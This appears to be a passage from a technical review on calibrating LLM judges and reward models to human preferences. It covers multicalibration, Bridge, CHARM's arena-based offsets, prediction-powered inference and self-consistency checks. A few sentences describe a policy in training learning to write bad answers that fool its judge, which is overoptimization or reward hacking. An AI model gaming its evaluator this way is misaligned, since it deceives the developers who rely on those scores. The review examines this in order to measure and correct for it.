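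Developers can also apply an increasing function to the scores of individual responses instead of to the margins between responses. Like any rescaling that preserves order, this does not reduce overoptimization under best-of-n sampling.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three LLM judges graded diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel did. The researchers fit a separate isotonic curve for each judge on each of four criteria, using 300 of the panel's scores for models' diagnoses and 30 of its evaluations of the ward's own diagnoses. This removed the average difference from the panel, as the method guarantees. But the curves also narrowed the range of the scores, because they raised all of them on a scale that stops at 5.

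### Opposite errors under one curve

All three methods give the same correction to every pair with the same margin, so they can't repair errors that cancel out at that margin. Suppose an LLM judge gives the first response a 60% chance of being preferred in each of 200 pairs. In 100 of them the first response is longer, and people prefer it in 45. In the other 100 it is shorter, and people prefer it in 75. Overall, people prefer the first response in 120 of the 200 pairs, or 60%. A single curve therefore leaves the 60% unchanged, although that probability is 15 points too high when the first response is longer and 15 points too low when it is shorter.

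Reward models have the same problem across prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that one score may correspond to different probabilities for a coding question and a creative writing prompt, and that a single Platt or isotonic fit can't capture this without separate calibration data for each kind of prompt. But fitting separate curves soon leaves too few labels for each one, because groups overlap. Two positions, three length relations and four combinations of model families already make 24 groups.

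### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires one set of predictions to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to LLM judges in a method named CaLLM. Let Y be 1 if a person prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let f be the predicted probability of that. For a group, let g be 1 for the pairs that belong to it and 0 for the rest. The predictions are multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group and every band I of probabilities,

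|E[(Y − f) · g · 1(f in I)]| ≤ α · τ_g, with τ_g = √E[g · f · (1 − f)].

The left side is the average error among the group's pairs in that band, multiplied by their share of all pairs. The factor τ_g adjusts the tolerance for randomness in the votes. In the example, the pairs with a longer first response have an average error of 0.15 and make up half the data, so the left side is 0.075. When τ_g is 0.35, the judge meets the condition only if α is at least 0.22.

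CaLLM turns each suspected bias into a set of groups. It first names the two responses A and B by a rule unrelated to the verdict, such as the alphabetical order of the models that wrote them. Without these names, position would not distinguish one pair from another, because every pair has a first and a second response. The position groups are based on whether A came first or second, the length groups on whether A is shorter than B, equally long or longer, and the family groups on whether A, B, both or neither came from the judge's own model family.

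The classical algorithm repeatedly searches for a group and a band where the average error is still too large, then shifts the predictions there by that error. In the example, it would lower 60% to 45% for pairs with a longer first response and raise it to 75% for the others. A shift that corrects one group can increase the average error in an overlapping group, so the algorithm may have to return to a group several times. It still has to stop, because each shift lowers the mean squared error of the shifted predictions by the square of their average error, here 0.0225, and squared error can't fall below zero.

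CaLLM uses a program called MCGrad, which searches with decision trees for places where the judge is miscalibrated, so it doesn't need a list of groups. MCGrad's inputs are the judge's stated probability and a compressed numerical summary of how the two responses differ, computed from a language model's internal representation of each.

### Why it helps to name a bias

A bias can escape this search if the inputs contain no trace of it. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proves an upper bound on the bias that remains in any group. The bound has three parts:

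- the error that the tolerance α still allows
- the part of the judge's error that the inputs don't reveal, multiplied by the part of the group's membership that they don't reveal
- the systematic error that the inputs do reveal but the correction has left in place, multiplied by the error in approximating the group from those inputs

The last two parts are products, so each is small if either of its factors is small. The inputs can therefore keep a group's error low without identifying its members. On PKU, a dataset of safety-related prompts, trees predicted the position group no better than chance, yet CaLLM cut the position error from 12.3% to 2.8%. The bound also divides the sum by the group's share of the data, so it is looser for rare groups.

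If the inputs contain no information about either the judge's error or the group, no correction based on them can work. Suppose a judge states 50% for every pair, while people prefer the first response 70% of the time in one half of the data and 30% in the other. If the inputs look the same in both halves, the predictions appear perfectly calibrated because people prefer the first response 50% of the time overall. Adding group membership to the inputs removes both products from the bound, leaving only the error that the tolerance allows. Developers who already suspect a length bias should therefore include response lengths in the inputs.

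Correcting groups can also make the judge more accurate. In the 200 pairs above, the judge chose the first response every time and was right in 120. After the correction, it chooses the second response whenever the first is longer, and it is right in 55 + 75 = 130. A second theorem guarantees that accuracy rises by at least the average of |2f − 1| over the changed decisions, times their share of all pairs, minus an allowance for the tolerance. Here the product is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points, which matches the rise from 60% to 65%.

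The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge on five sets of human preferences. The error measure sorts a group's pairs by stated probability, keeps a running total of outcomes minus probabilities, and takes the range of that total. The table gives the largest error of any length group and the log loss.

| Dataset | Pairs | Length error, raw judge | CaLLM | CaLLM with groups named | Log loss, raw judge | Platt scaling | CaLLM |
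|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Arena conversations | 53,800 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

CaLLM had a lower group error than Platt and temperature scaling in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, and it raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average over the raw judge. It also beat methods that target one bias. On RewardBench, asking the judge twice with the responses swapped gave the lowest position error, but its error over all the named groups and their overlaps was 11.7%, compared with 7.3% for CaLLM.

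Platt scaling, which fits a single curve, achieved more than 60% of CaLLM's reduction in log loss on every dataset except RewardBench. CaLLM also depends on having many labels. It used four fifths of each dataset for fitting, about 59,000 pairs on PKU but fewer than 600 on MT-Bench, where it barely reduced the length error.

With tens of thousands of labels and detailed information about the responses, CaLLM also becomes partly a new preference model, so removing the judge's biases may not account for all of its gain in accuracy. Biases that the raters themselves share, such as a preference for longer responses, remain.

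### A model of how judges differ from people

With few labels, developers can fit a small set of named differences instead of searching for groups. Bridge, a statistical model that Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, designed for LLM judges, assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality. If people's underlying score for a response is H, the judge's is

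L = β · H + γ · X,

where X lists measurable features such as length, and γ holds one coefficient for each. Cutoffs on these scales turn the underlying scores into ratings or into a choice between two responses.

Nobody observes H or L directly, so Bridge starts with the probability the judge gives to each possible rating, either read from the model's output or estimated from 50 repeated judgments. It finds the L that best reproduces those probabilities, then fits a regression of the human labels on L and X. Solving the equation for H gives the corrected score, (L − γ · X)/β. Suppose β is 1 and the coefficient for length is −0.5. If a response is one standard deviation longer than average, the judge scores it 0.5 lower than people would, and the correction adds 0.5.

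Without features, Bridge resembles Platt scaling for ratings with several levels. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this version with 20 to 320 human labels and averaged the results over six judges. This version improved on the raw judgments in accuracy, calibration and log loss on both datasets, and it matched or beat an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities.

The coefficients indicate that all six LLM judges scored longer responses lower than people did, on both datasets, although researchers often assume that such judges overrate long answers. A developer who penalized length on that assumption would have moved these judges further from human opinion. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that earlier work reached the opposite conclusion because it compared whole systems instead of single responses. The judges also gave less credit than people for creative, engaging answers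 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous models' responses, and more credit for bold text. These coefficients describe associations, though, and could change if the model omits an important feature.

### How many labels a correction needs

A flexible correction can follow patterns that a simple one misses, but it needs more labels to do so reliably. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares the two with 100 and 1,500 labels. The simple correction is a straight line, α + β · score, with Bayesian estimates of its parameters. Its full version is hierarchical, pulling each grading criterion's line towards the average line, much as PEBS does for raters. The flexible correction is a flow model, a small neural network that moves each score along a continuous path to its corrected value.

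| Correction | Labels | Error in the overall average | Average error per item | Mismatch in distribution (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Flow | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Flow | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

On a scale from 1 to 5, a hundred labels were enough to remove most of the error in the average. With more labels, the flow kept improving but the line stopped, because the judge's errors followed a curve that no straight line can fit. Morandi recommends the line for 50 to 100 labels and the flow for 1,000 or more.

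The evidence for the first half of that rule is weak. At 100 labels, the flow already had the smaller error per item, and the line was better only at matching the distribution of scores, with a mismatch of 0.031 against 0.058. But when Morandi repeated the line's test with 50 random seeds, the line's average mismatch was 0.060. The flow ran on only one seed. The test also used GPT-4's ratings in place of human labels, and a formula generated the judge's scores, including the curve that the line could not fit. It covered only one grading criterion, so it could not measure the benefit of sharing information between criteria. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), a later paper on calibrating LLM judges, still lists a joint fit across different tasks as an open problem.

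With very few labels, a fit may not exist. If an evaluator happens to be right on all ten labelled pairs, the log loss of Platt scaling keeps falling as the slope grows, so there is no best slope. *DIAL* (2026) addresses this problem by starting from the consensus of a panel of LLM judges and adjusting it with a small number of human comparisons. This worked well with budgets where a fit to the human comparisons alone often had no finite solution. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested panels of LLM judges and reward models on four benchmarks and found that keeping only the most accurate members can be the wrong choice when the aim is calibrated probabilities.

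### Taking the order from people

Ordinary isotonic regression keeps the evaluator's ranking of items and fits the score values to human labels. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) instead take the ranking from people and the score values from a model, reasoning that people are better at comparing items than at giving absolute scores.

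The first stage builds a consensus ranking from many people's comparisons. It estimates a score for each item and a reliability for each person, so that consistent raters count for more. Unlike Dawid–Skene error rates, these reliabilities can't turn a vote into evidence for the opposite answer. The second stage uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to find the scores that follow the consensus order and minimize the sum of squared differences from the model's scores.

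Suppose people rank four responses A, B, C and D from worst to best, and the model scores them 1, 6, 4 and 9. B and C are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both scores with their average, giving 1, 5, 5, 9. If the model had scored D as 2 instead, the last three scores would be in reverse order, and averaging them would give 1, 4, 4, 4. The method can therefore change the model's ranking, but where it disagrees with the human ranking, the method produces ties rather than the full human order.

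If the consensus order is correct, the new scores are always closer to the true ones than the old scores were, unless the old scores already followed that order. Xie and colleagues prove that the chance of this improvement approaches 1 as comparisons accumulate and the gaps between items outweigh the noise. The proof assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a bias they share. Even with a correct order, the method can't fix every error in the scores. For example, if the model scores everything 3 points too high but ranks the items correctly, the method changes nothing.

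One test used 490 texts of known reading difficulty and 12,728 comparisons by 624 people. The model was trained on part of the true levels with added noise. With the best aggregation method, the rank correlation with the true levels was 0.375 for people alone, 0.399 for the model alone and 0.410 for the combination. With methods that treated all raters as equally reliable, the combination reached only 0.373, so the model alone ranked the texts better. Combining the two reduced the mean squared error from the model's 29.0 to about 8 with every aggregation method, but people's scores alone already had errors between 7.8 and 9.0.

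A second dataset concerned the number of dots in images, and neither test involved reward models. The method would also be difficult to use for a policy in training, because it corrects items that people have already placed in the consensus order and gives no rule for correcting a response that nobody has compared with others.

### A constant can be calibrated too

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 configurations of LLM judges with 4,501 human ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. The raters had experience in the relevant occupation and used a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant that the response was acceptable without edits. Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Good ranking didn't prevent such errors. If a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge rates them 1, 2,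 3, 4 and 5, the order is the same, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

For the 32 configurations with nearly complete data, isotonic regression brought the average error on held-out ratings down to 0.003 points or less, but the corrected scores predicted individual workers' ratings poorly. They explained at most 8.5% of the variance in those ratings, and using the best judge reduced the typical error in predicting a rating only from 1.94 points to 1.85.

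When Lyu and Thompson calibrated the judges' scores directly to the probability of acceptance, the error in the estimated share of acceptable responses fell to 0.1 percentage points or less. A constant fitted to the same labels did about as well without using the judges' scores. If workers accept 61% of the training responses, predicting a 61% chance of acceptance for every new response gives nearly the right overall share, whatever the responses contain.

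Even this success depended on calibrating to the right quantity. Calibrating scores to the average rating and then counting those of 7 or more gave a median error of 10.7 points in the share of acceptable responses. Suppose half of the responses deserve a 9 and half a 5, but the judge scores them all the same. Each then gets a calibrated score of 7 and counts as acceptable, although only half are.

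The judges could still be useful despite the low share of variance they explained. Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variance must reflect differences between workers that no judge could predict. Twenty-five of the configurations also ordered at least 60% of pairs as the workers did, counting ties as half. But a simple regression on the words in each response reached 64.3%, close to the best judge's 65.8%.

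Calibration therefore doesn't prove that an evaluator can tell a good response from a bad one. It also doesn't prove that the scores are right within groups that nobody checked, or that they will stay right when a policy in training starts writing different responses. To show that the evaluator's scores are informative, developers have to compare them with a constant fitted to the same labels, using a measure such as log loss that rewards telling responses apart.

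In *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, the raw judge had a log loss of 0.73 to 0.76 on the three largest datasets, which is worse than the 0.69 from stating 50% for every pair. Platt scaling lowered the loss to 0.63 or 0.64, so the judge did carry information about people's preferences, but its overconfidence had raised the loss enough to hide this.

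## Correcting averages with crowd win rates and small human samples

An evaluator sometimes needs to be right only on average, such as when developers want to know which of two models people prefer or what share of a model's answers people would accept. Average human judgments are cheaper to obtain than a label for every response. Public voting sites publish ratings for many models, and a few hundred labels are enough to estimate an evaluator's average error.

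### From arena ratings to a score offset

Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to its visitors' votes between anonymous models and gives each model a single rating for all its answers. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a model rated d points below its opponent has an expected win rate of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a tie counts as half a win.

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings with the average scores that five reward models gave to many models' answers. The scores mostly rose with the ratings, but some models scored far higher than their ratings warranted. One was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference data. Other overvalued models had similar training, which may cause the bias.

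CHARM corrects this bias in five steps:

1. Choose a model that the reward model overvalues and a reference model to compare it with.
2. Let both models answer the same prompts, and score the answers with the reward model.
3. Calculate the overvalued model's expected win rate P from the two arena ratings.
4. Find the offset Δ that, when added to all the overvalued model's scores, brings the average of σ(its score + Δ − the reference model's score) to P.
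5. Label the answer with the higher corrected score as preferred in each pair, and train the reward model further on these labels.

Suppose the overvalued model's rating is 100 points below the reference model's. Its expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or 36%. If the reward model scores the overvalued model's answer exactly 1 point higher than the reference model's on every prompt, the predicted win rate is σ(1), or 73%. A win rate of 36% requires a margin of −0.58, so the offset is −0.58 − 1 = −1.58.

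In this example, the fifth step overcorrects. Every margin is now −0.58, so the overvalued model loses every pair, although people would prefer its answer in 36% of them. With real data the margins vary, and the offset reverses only those between 0 and 1.58. Even so, the model's share of wins after relabelling may not equal P. Soft labels would preserve the probabilities, but CHARM uses all-or-nothing labels.

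To measure the bias, Zhu and colleagues define a mismatch degree,

|P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P),

where P̂ is the win rate according to the reward model. It is 0 when the two win rates agree and 1 when they are as far apart as possible. In the example it is (0.73 − 0.36) / 0.64, or 0.58.

### What retraining changed

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO as the overvalued model and GPT-4o-mini as the reference, with 20,000 prompts. Gemma's rating of 1216 and GPT-4o-mini's rating of 1272 imply that Gemma should win 42% of the time. The reward model Skywork had a mismatch degree of 0.639, so it gave Gemma a win rate of about 79%.

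As a control, Zhu and colleagues also trained each reward model on the same pairs with labels from its own uncorrected scores. The table shows percentage accuracy on RM-Bench and on the hard chat questions of RewardBench. In RM-Bench, the differences between right and wrong answers are subtle and the style varies.

| Reward model | Mismatch degree | RM-Bench: original | Control | CHARM | RewardBench: original | Control | CHARM |
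|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 65.7 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 60.5 | 62.5 | 65.1 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 58.1 | 58.7 | 57.8 |

The gains were modest and came mainly from chat. Skywork's accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench rose from 68.7% to 73.9%, compared with 68.9% for the control. For Mistral, the control matched CHARM's average on RM-Bench, so the extra training alone could explain that gain. BTRM had little bias to begin with, and it performed slightly worse on both benchmarks after CHARM.

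The same pattern appeared when Zhu and colleagues kept Skywork as the reward model and changed the pair of models. With Llama-3.1-8B against GPT-4o-mini, where the mismatch degree was only 0.032, RM-Bench accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.8%. Across the experiments, the mismatch degree correlated with the gain at 0.75. But it predicts the size of the gain only roughly, since one pair with a mismatch of 0.633 gained 0.5 points and another with 0.155 gained 0.8.

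The correction barely depended on when the ratings were collected. Later ratings put Gemma 62 points higher and GPT-4o-mini 43 points higher, but using them only changed RM-Bench accuracy from 71.5% to 71.4%. Training Skywork directly on 55,000 real arena votes worked much worse, as its accuracy fell to 60.4% and the mismatch degree was still 0.459. Zhu and colleagues say this is because such datasets contain too few votes on the overvalued model, whereas a model's rating also draws on its opponents' results against other models.

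Better scores also led to slightly better training. Zhu and colleagues used Skywork's choices to train a 7-billion-parameter language model that had followed every instruction on 56.8% of prompts. That share fell to 56.2% after training with the original reward model and rose to 57.7% with the corrected one.

### What one offset cannot fix

An offset lowers the scores of all of a model's answers by the same amount, including answers the reward model scored correctly. The error also varies by subject. For Skywork, the mismatch degree ranged from 0.322 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.894 on factual questions. Fitting a separate offset for each of six kinds of prompt raised RM-Bench accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 71.4% for a single offset.

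The input to a reward model also doesn't identify which model wrote an answer, so retraining can only lower its scores for features that the overvalued model's answers tend to have. In the original labels, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones. The correction lowered that ratio to 0.61 and the ratio for bold text from 1.24 to 0.87, so both became more common in rejected answers. Penalizing these features may help against empty decoration, but it also lowers the scores of good answers that use them.

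Matching average win rates may not be the best aim for a reward model used in training. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes an experiment in which LMArena trained a copy of the same language model with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 votes on the results. How well a reward model ranked existing models had almost no correlation with how much people liked the model trained on its choices. Accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor of how much people liked the trained model.

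For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on hard prompts, but chose the response people preferred in only 57% of pairs. InternLM2-7B-Reward had a rank correlation of 0.76 and an accuracy of 62%. The language model trained with InternLM2's choices was rated 31 points higher than the one trained with Skywork's, which implies it would win 54% of comparisons between them. Nine reward models are a small sample, but the result suggests judging CHARM by its accuracy on pairs rather than by how closely its win rates match the arena's.

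### Arena ratings as a measure of human preference

CHARM treats the arena's ratings as correct, but critics have questioned them on several grounds. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million arena contests and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

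Choosing the best of many noisy results inflates its rating, even if all the variants are equally good. If ten equally good variants each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. In CHARM, an error of that size would raise an expected win rate from 50% to 52%.

Companies can also train for the arena. According to Singh and colleagues, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In their experiment, increasing the share of arena data in training from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test based on arena prompts. A high rating may therefore partly reflect training on similar questions. If this inflated GPT-4o-mini's rating, CHARM's target for Gemma was too low and its offset too large.

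The organizers had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues argue that such removals can violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and make the ratings unreliable. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the arena.

Even with fairer rules, it would still be unclear what the votes measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than how well models perform on long tasks with real consequences. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the arena.

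### Correcting an average with the judge's error rates

Developers who need an average for their own task can collect a small sample of human labels instead. Suppose they want to know θ, the share of a model's answers that people would accept, and an LLM judge accepts a share p. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses two properties of the judge:

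- sensitivity, q₁, is the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts
- specificity, q₀, is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects

The judge accepts a share q₁ of the acceptable answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − q₀ of the unacceptable ones. This gives

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If people would accept 50% of a model's answers, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% accepts 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. The formula recovers the true share as (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5. If people would accept 90% of another model's answers, this judge accepts 84%. It therefore overrates the weaker model, underrates the stronger one, and shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

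The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The closer it is to 0, the more the division magnifies any error in p, q₀ or q₁.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that estimates the judge's average error directly. Developers subtract the judge's verdicts from the human labels on the labelled sample, average the differences, and add the result to the judge's average on the unlabelled answers. The method works for numerical scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts, so it can also correct a reward model's average score if people rate the same quantity.

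A later version adds a weight λ for the judge:

estimate = people's average on the labelled sample + λ · (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled sample).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. The weight with the lowest variance is

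λ = Cov(human label, judge's verdict) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(judge's verdict)),

where n is the number of labelled answers and N the number of unlabelled ones.

Suppose people label a random sample of 200 answers and accept 100. The judge accepts 90 of those 100 and 30 of the rest, so it accepts 60% of the sample, compared with 63% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. The sample gives q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7, an average error of 10 points and a best weight of 0.61.

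| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.63 | 63.0% | 0.5, ignoring the bias |
| People alone | 100 / 200 | 50.0% | 3.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | (0.63 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 | 55.0% | 4.5 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.50 + (0.63 − 0.60) | 53.0% | 3.1 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.61 | 0.50 + 0.61 × (0.63 − 0.60) | 51.8% | 2.8 |

The estimates differ because the methods treat the 3-point gap between the judge's two acceptance rates differently. The sensitivity–specificity formula assumes that the unlabelled answers are really better. Since this judge's acceptance rate rises by only 0.6 points for each point of true quality, the formula turns 3 points into 5. But a 3-point gap can easily arise by chance in a random sample of 200, and magnifying a chance gap only adds noise. The tuned version instead shrinks the gap to 1.8 points.

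In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this ranking of the methods holds generally for large random samples. Unless the judge is perfect, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the sensitivity–specificity correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, no well-behaved estimator has lower variance than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

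Their test on real data used votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per comparison. They used 10% of the votes as the labelled sample, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. With the sensitivity–specificity correction, the 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which leaves the winner almost entirely uncertain. The intervals averaged 35 to 44 points with untuned prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with the tuned version. In three of the six combinations of judge and opposing model, the raw judge's interval never contained the true win rate.

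### When the labelled sample differs from the test data

Prediction-powered inference requires a random labelled sample. If developers reuse old labels, the average error they measured may no longer apply. The sensitivity–specificity correction needs only q₀ and q₁ to stay the same, so it still works when the share of acceptable answers changes. Lee and colleagues favour it for this reason, and confirmed the advantage in simulations.

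The table uses the judge from the earlier example and assumes samples large enough to ignore chance. In both cases, people would accept 50% of the new model's answers. In the first case, the old labels come from a better model, with 75% acceptable answers. In the second, the old model was as good as the new one, but the new one has learned to write bad answers that fool the judge, so the judge's specificity has fallen from 70% to 50%.

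| Estimate of the true 50% | Old answers were better | New answers fool the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 70% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 67% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 66% | 56% |

When only the share of acceptable answers has changed, the sensitivity–specificity correction is exactly right, and the tuned method does worst because it relies most on the old human average. When the new answers fool the judge, the sensitivity–specificity correction does worst of the three because it attributes the judge's extra mistakes to better answers. Overoptimization is likely to produce answers that fool the judge, and neither method can then rely on old labels.

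If the judge's error rates depend on something measurable, such as length, developers can estimate them separately for short and long answers. Lee and colleagues suggest this, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a similar extension in a maximum-likelihood method. For a policy in training, it is safer to draw a new random sample from its current answers and use prediction-powered inference. Regular samples also help developers monitor an evaluator over time.

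### High agreement is not enough

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows why it is unsafe to use a judge's raw averages after finding high agreement with a few human labels, as developers often do. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of each model's answers can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15, if all its errors favor the first model and count against the second. It could then rank the two models wrongly even though their true scores differ by almost 30 points.

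A judge can even reverse a ranking of models. Suppose it grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. The models' scores can then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks correct answers to those questions as wrong, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated experiments in which two systems were equally good but the judge was biased. On rating scales, tests of the judge's raw scores produced the most false findings when its agreement with people was 0.80 to 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect". This is likely because a consistent judge has little random error to mask its bias, so a small bias looks like a significant difference. Prediction-powered tests kept the rate of false findings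 near the intended 5%.

Developers must draw the labelled answers for these tests at random. They can't use the same answers to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then seem more accurate than it is. Arawjo recommends 30 or more labels for each system compared and sets 15 as the minimum. The weight λ is hard to estimate from so few labels, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that even unlimited verdicts from the judge don't remove this problem.

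### When a judge adds little

If developers have human labels anyway, the judge is useful only if it makes their estimate more precise than the labels alone would. For tuned prediction-powered inference, the gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts:

effective number of labels = n / (1 − ρ² · (1 − n / total number of answers)).

In the example with 200 labels, ρ² is 0.375 and the total is 10,200, so the 200 labels are worth about 316 labels. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is about 0.4 or higher. At about 0.4, labels counted for 1.57 times their number on average. Below about 0.2, the gain can be close to zero.

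Many judges fall below that level. The best combination in Chen and colleagues' test had a ρ² of about 0.2, and the worst about 0.02. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give a 90% interval 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the 27 to 30 points of the best corrected estimates, so the judges seem to have saved no human labels. In Lyu and Thompson's study of workplace tasks, the judges' corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings, which would make 100 human labels as informative as at most 109 labels without a judge.

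The sensitivity–specificity correction needs an even better judge. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat the human labels alone, however many answers the judge scores. If both are 90%, it does so only when the true share is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

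The gain also shrinks as the model being evaluated improves. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction of its yes-or-no verdicts can more than double the effective number of human labels. For example, if a judge answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, regardless of whether the model does, and its verdicts are unlimited, 100 human labels are worth 271 for a model with 60% accuracy, 164 for one with 90%, and only 114 for one with 98%. Most of the strongest model's answers that the judge marks wrong are right. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings beyond a factor of two only when the best available models judged much weaker ones.

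An LLM judge is therefore most useful for weaker models and well-defined tasks, where it makes few mistakes. For safety and mental health, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) keeps expert ratings as the standard and uses LLM ratings only to supplement them.

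## Checking the evaluator's judgments against one another

The corrections described so far all start from human judgments, but developers can also test an evaluator without them. They can ask it for several judgments that should be consistent and count how often they conflict. For example, if an LLM judge picks response A when A comes first and response B when B comes first, the two verdicts can't both be right, regardless of which response people would prefer.

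### Order, scores and wording

The simplest check is to show the judge the same two responses in both orders. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts intra-pair instability. Six responses to one prompt make 15 pairs, so a judge that contradicts itself on three of them has an instability of 0.2. A tie in one order and a winner in the other also counts as a contradiction.

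This measure mixes position bias with randomness. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), LLM judges were 86% consistent across repeated trials with random sampling. A judge that changes its verdict in 14% of identical repeats would also contradict itself in about 14% of swapped pairs, even with no position bias. Repeating each order several times separates the two effects. Both orders are needed because a judge that always picks the first response is perfectly consistent within a single order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports judges with self-agreement above 0.95 despite severe position bias.

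A second check compares the scores a judge gives two responses separately with its direct choice between them. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) defines the conflict ratio as the share of pairs where the scores and the choice don't match. Equal scores conflict with any choice of a winner, so a judge that uses a five-point scale can have a high conflict ratio just because it gives many responses a 4.

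The two checks rank judges differently. Feng and colleagues ran both on thirteen LLMs. On answers of similar quality, Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself most often when the order of the answers changed, on 57% of pairs, but its scores matched its choices on 40%, the third-best result. Gemini-2.5-Pro contradicted itself least often, on 25% of pairs, but its scores matched its choices on only about a third.

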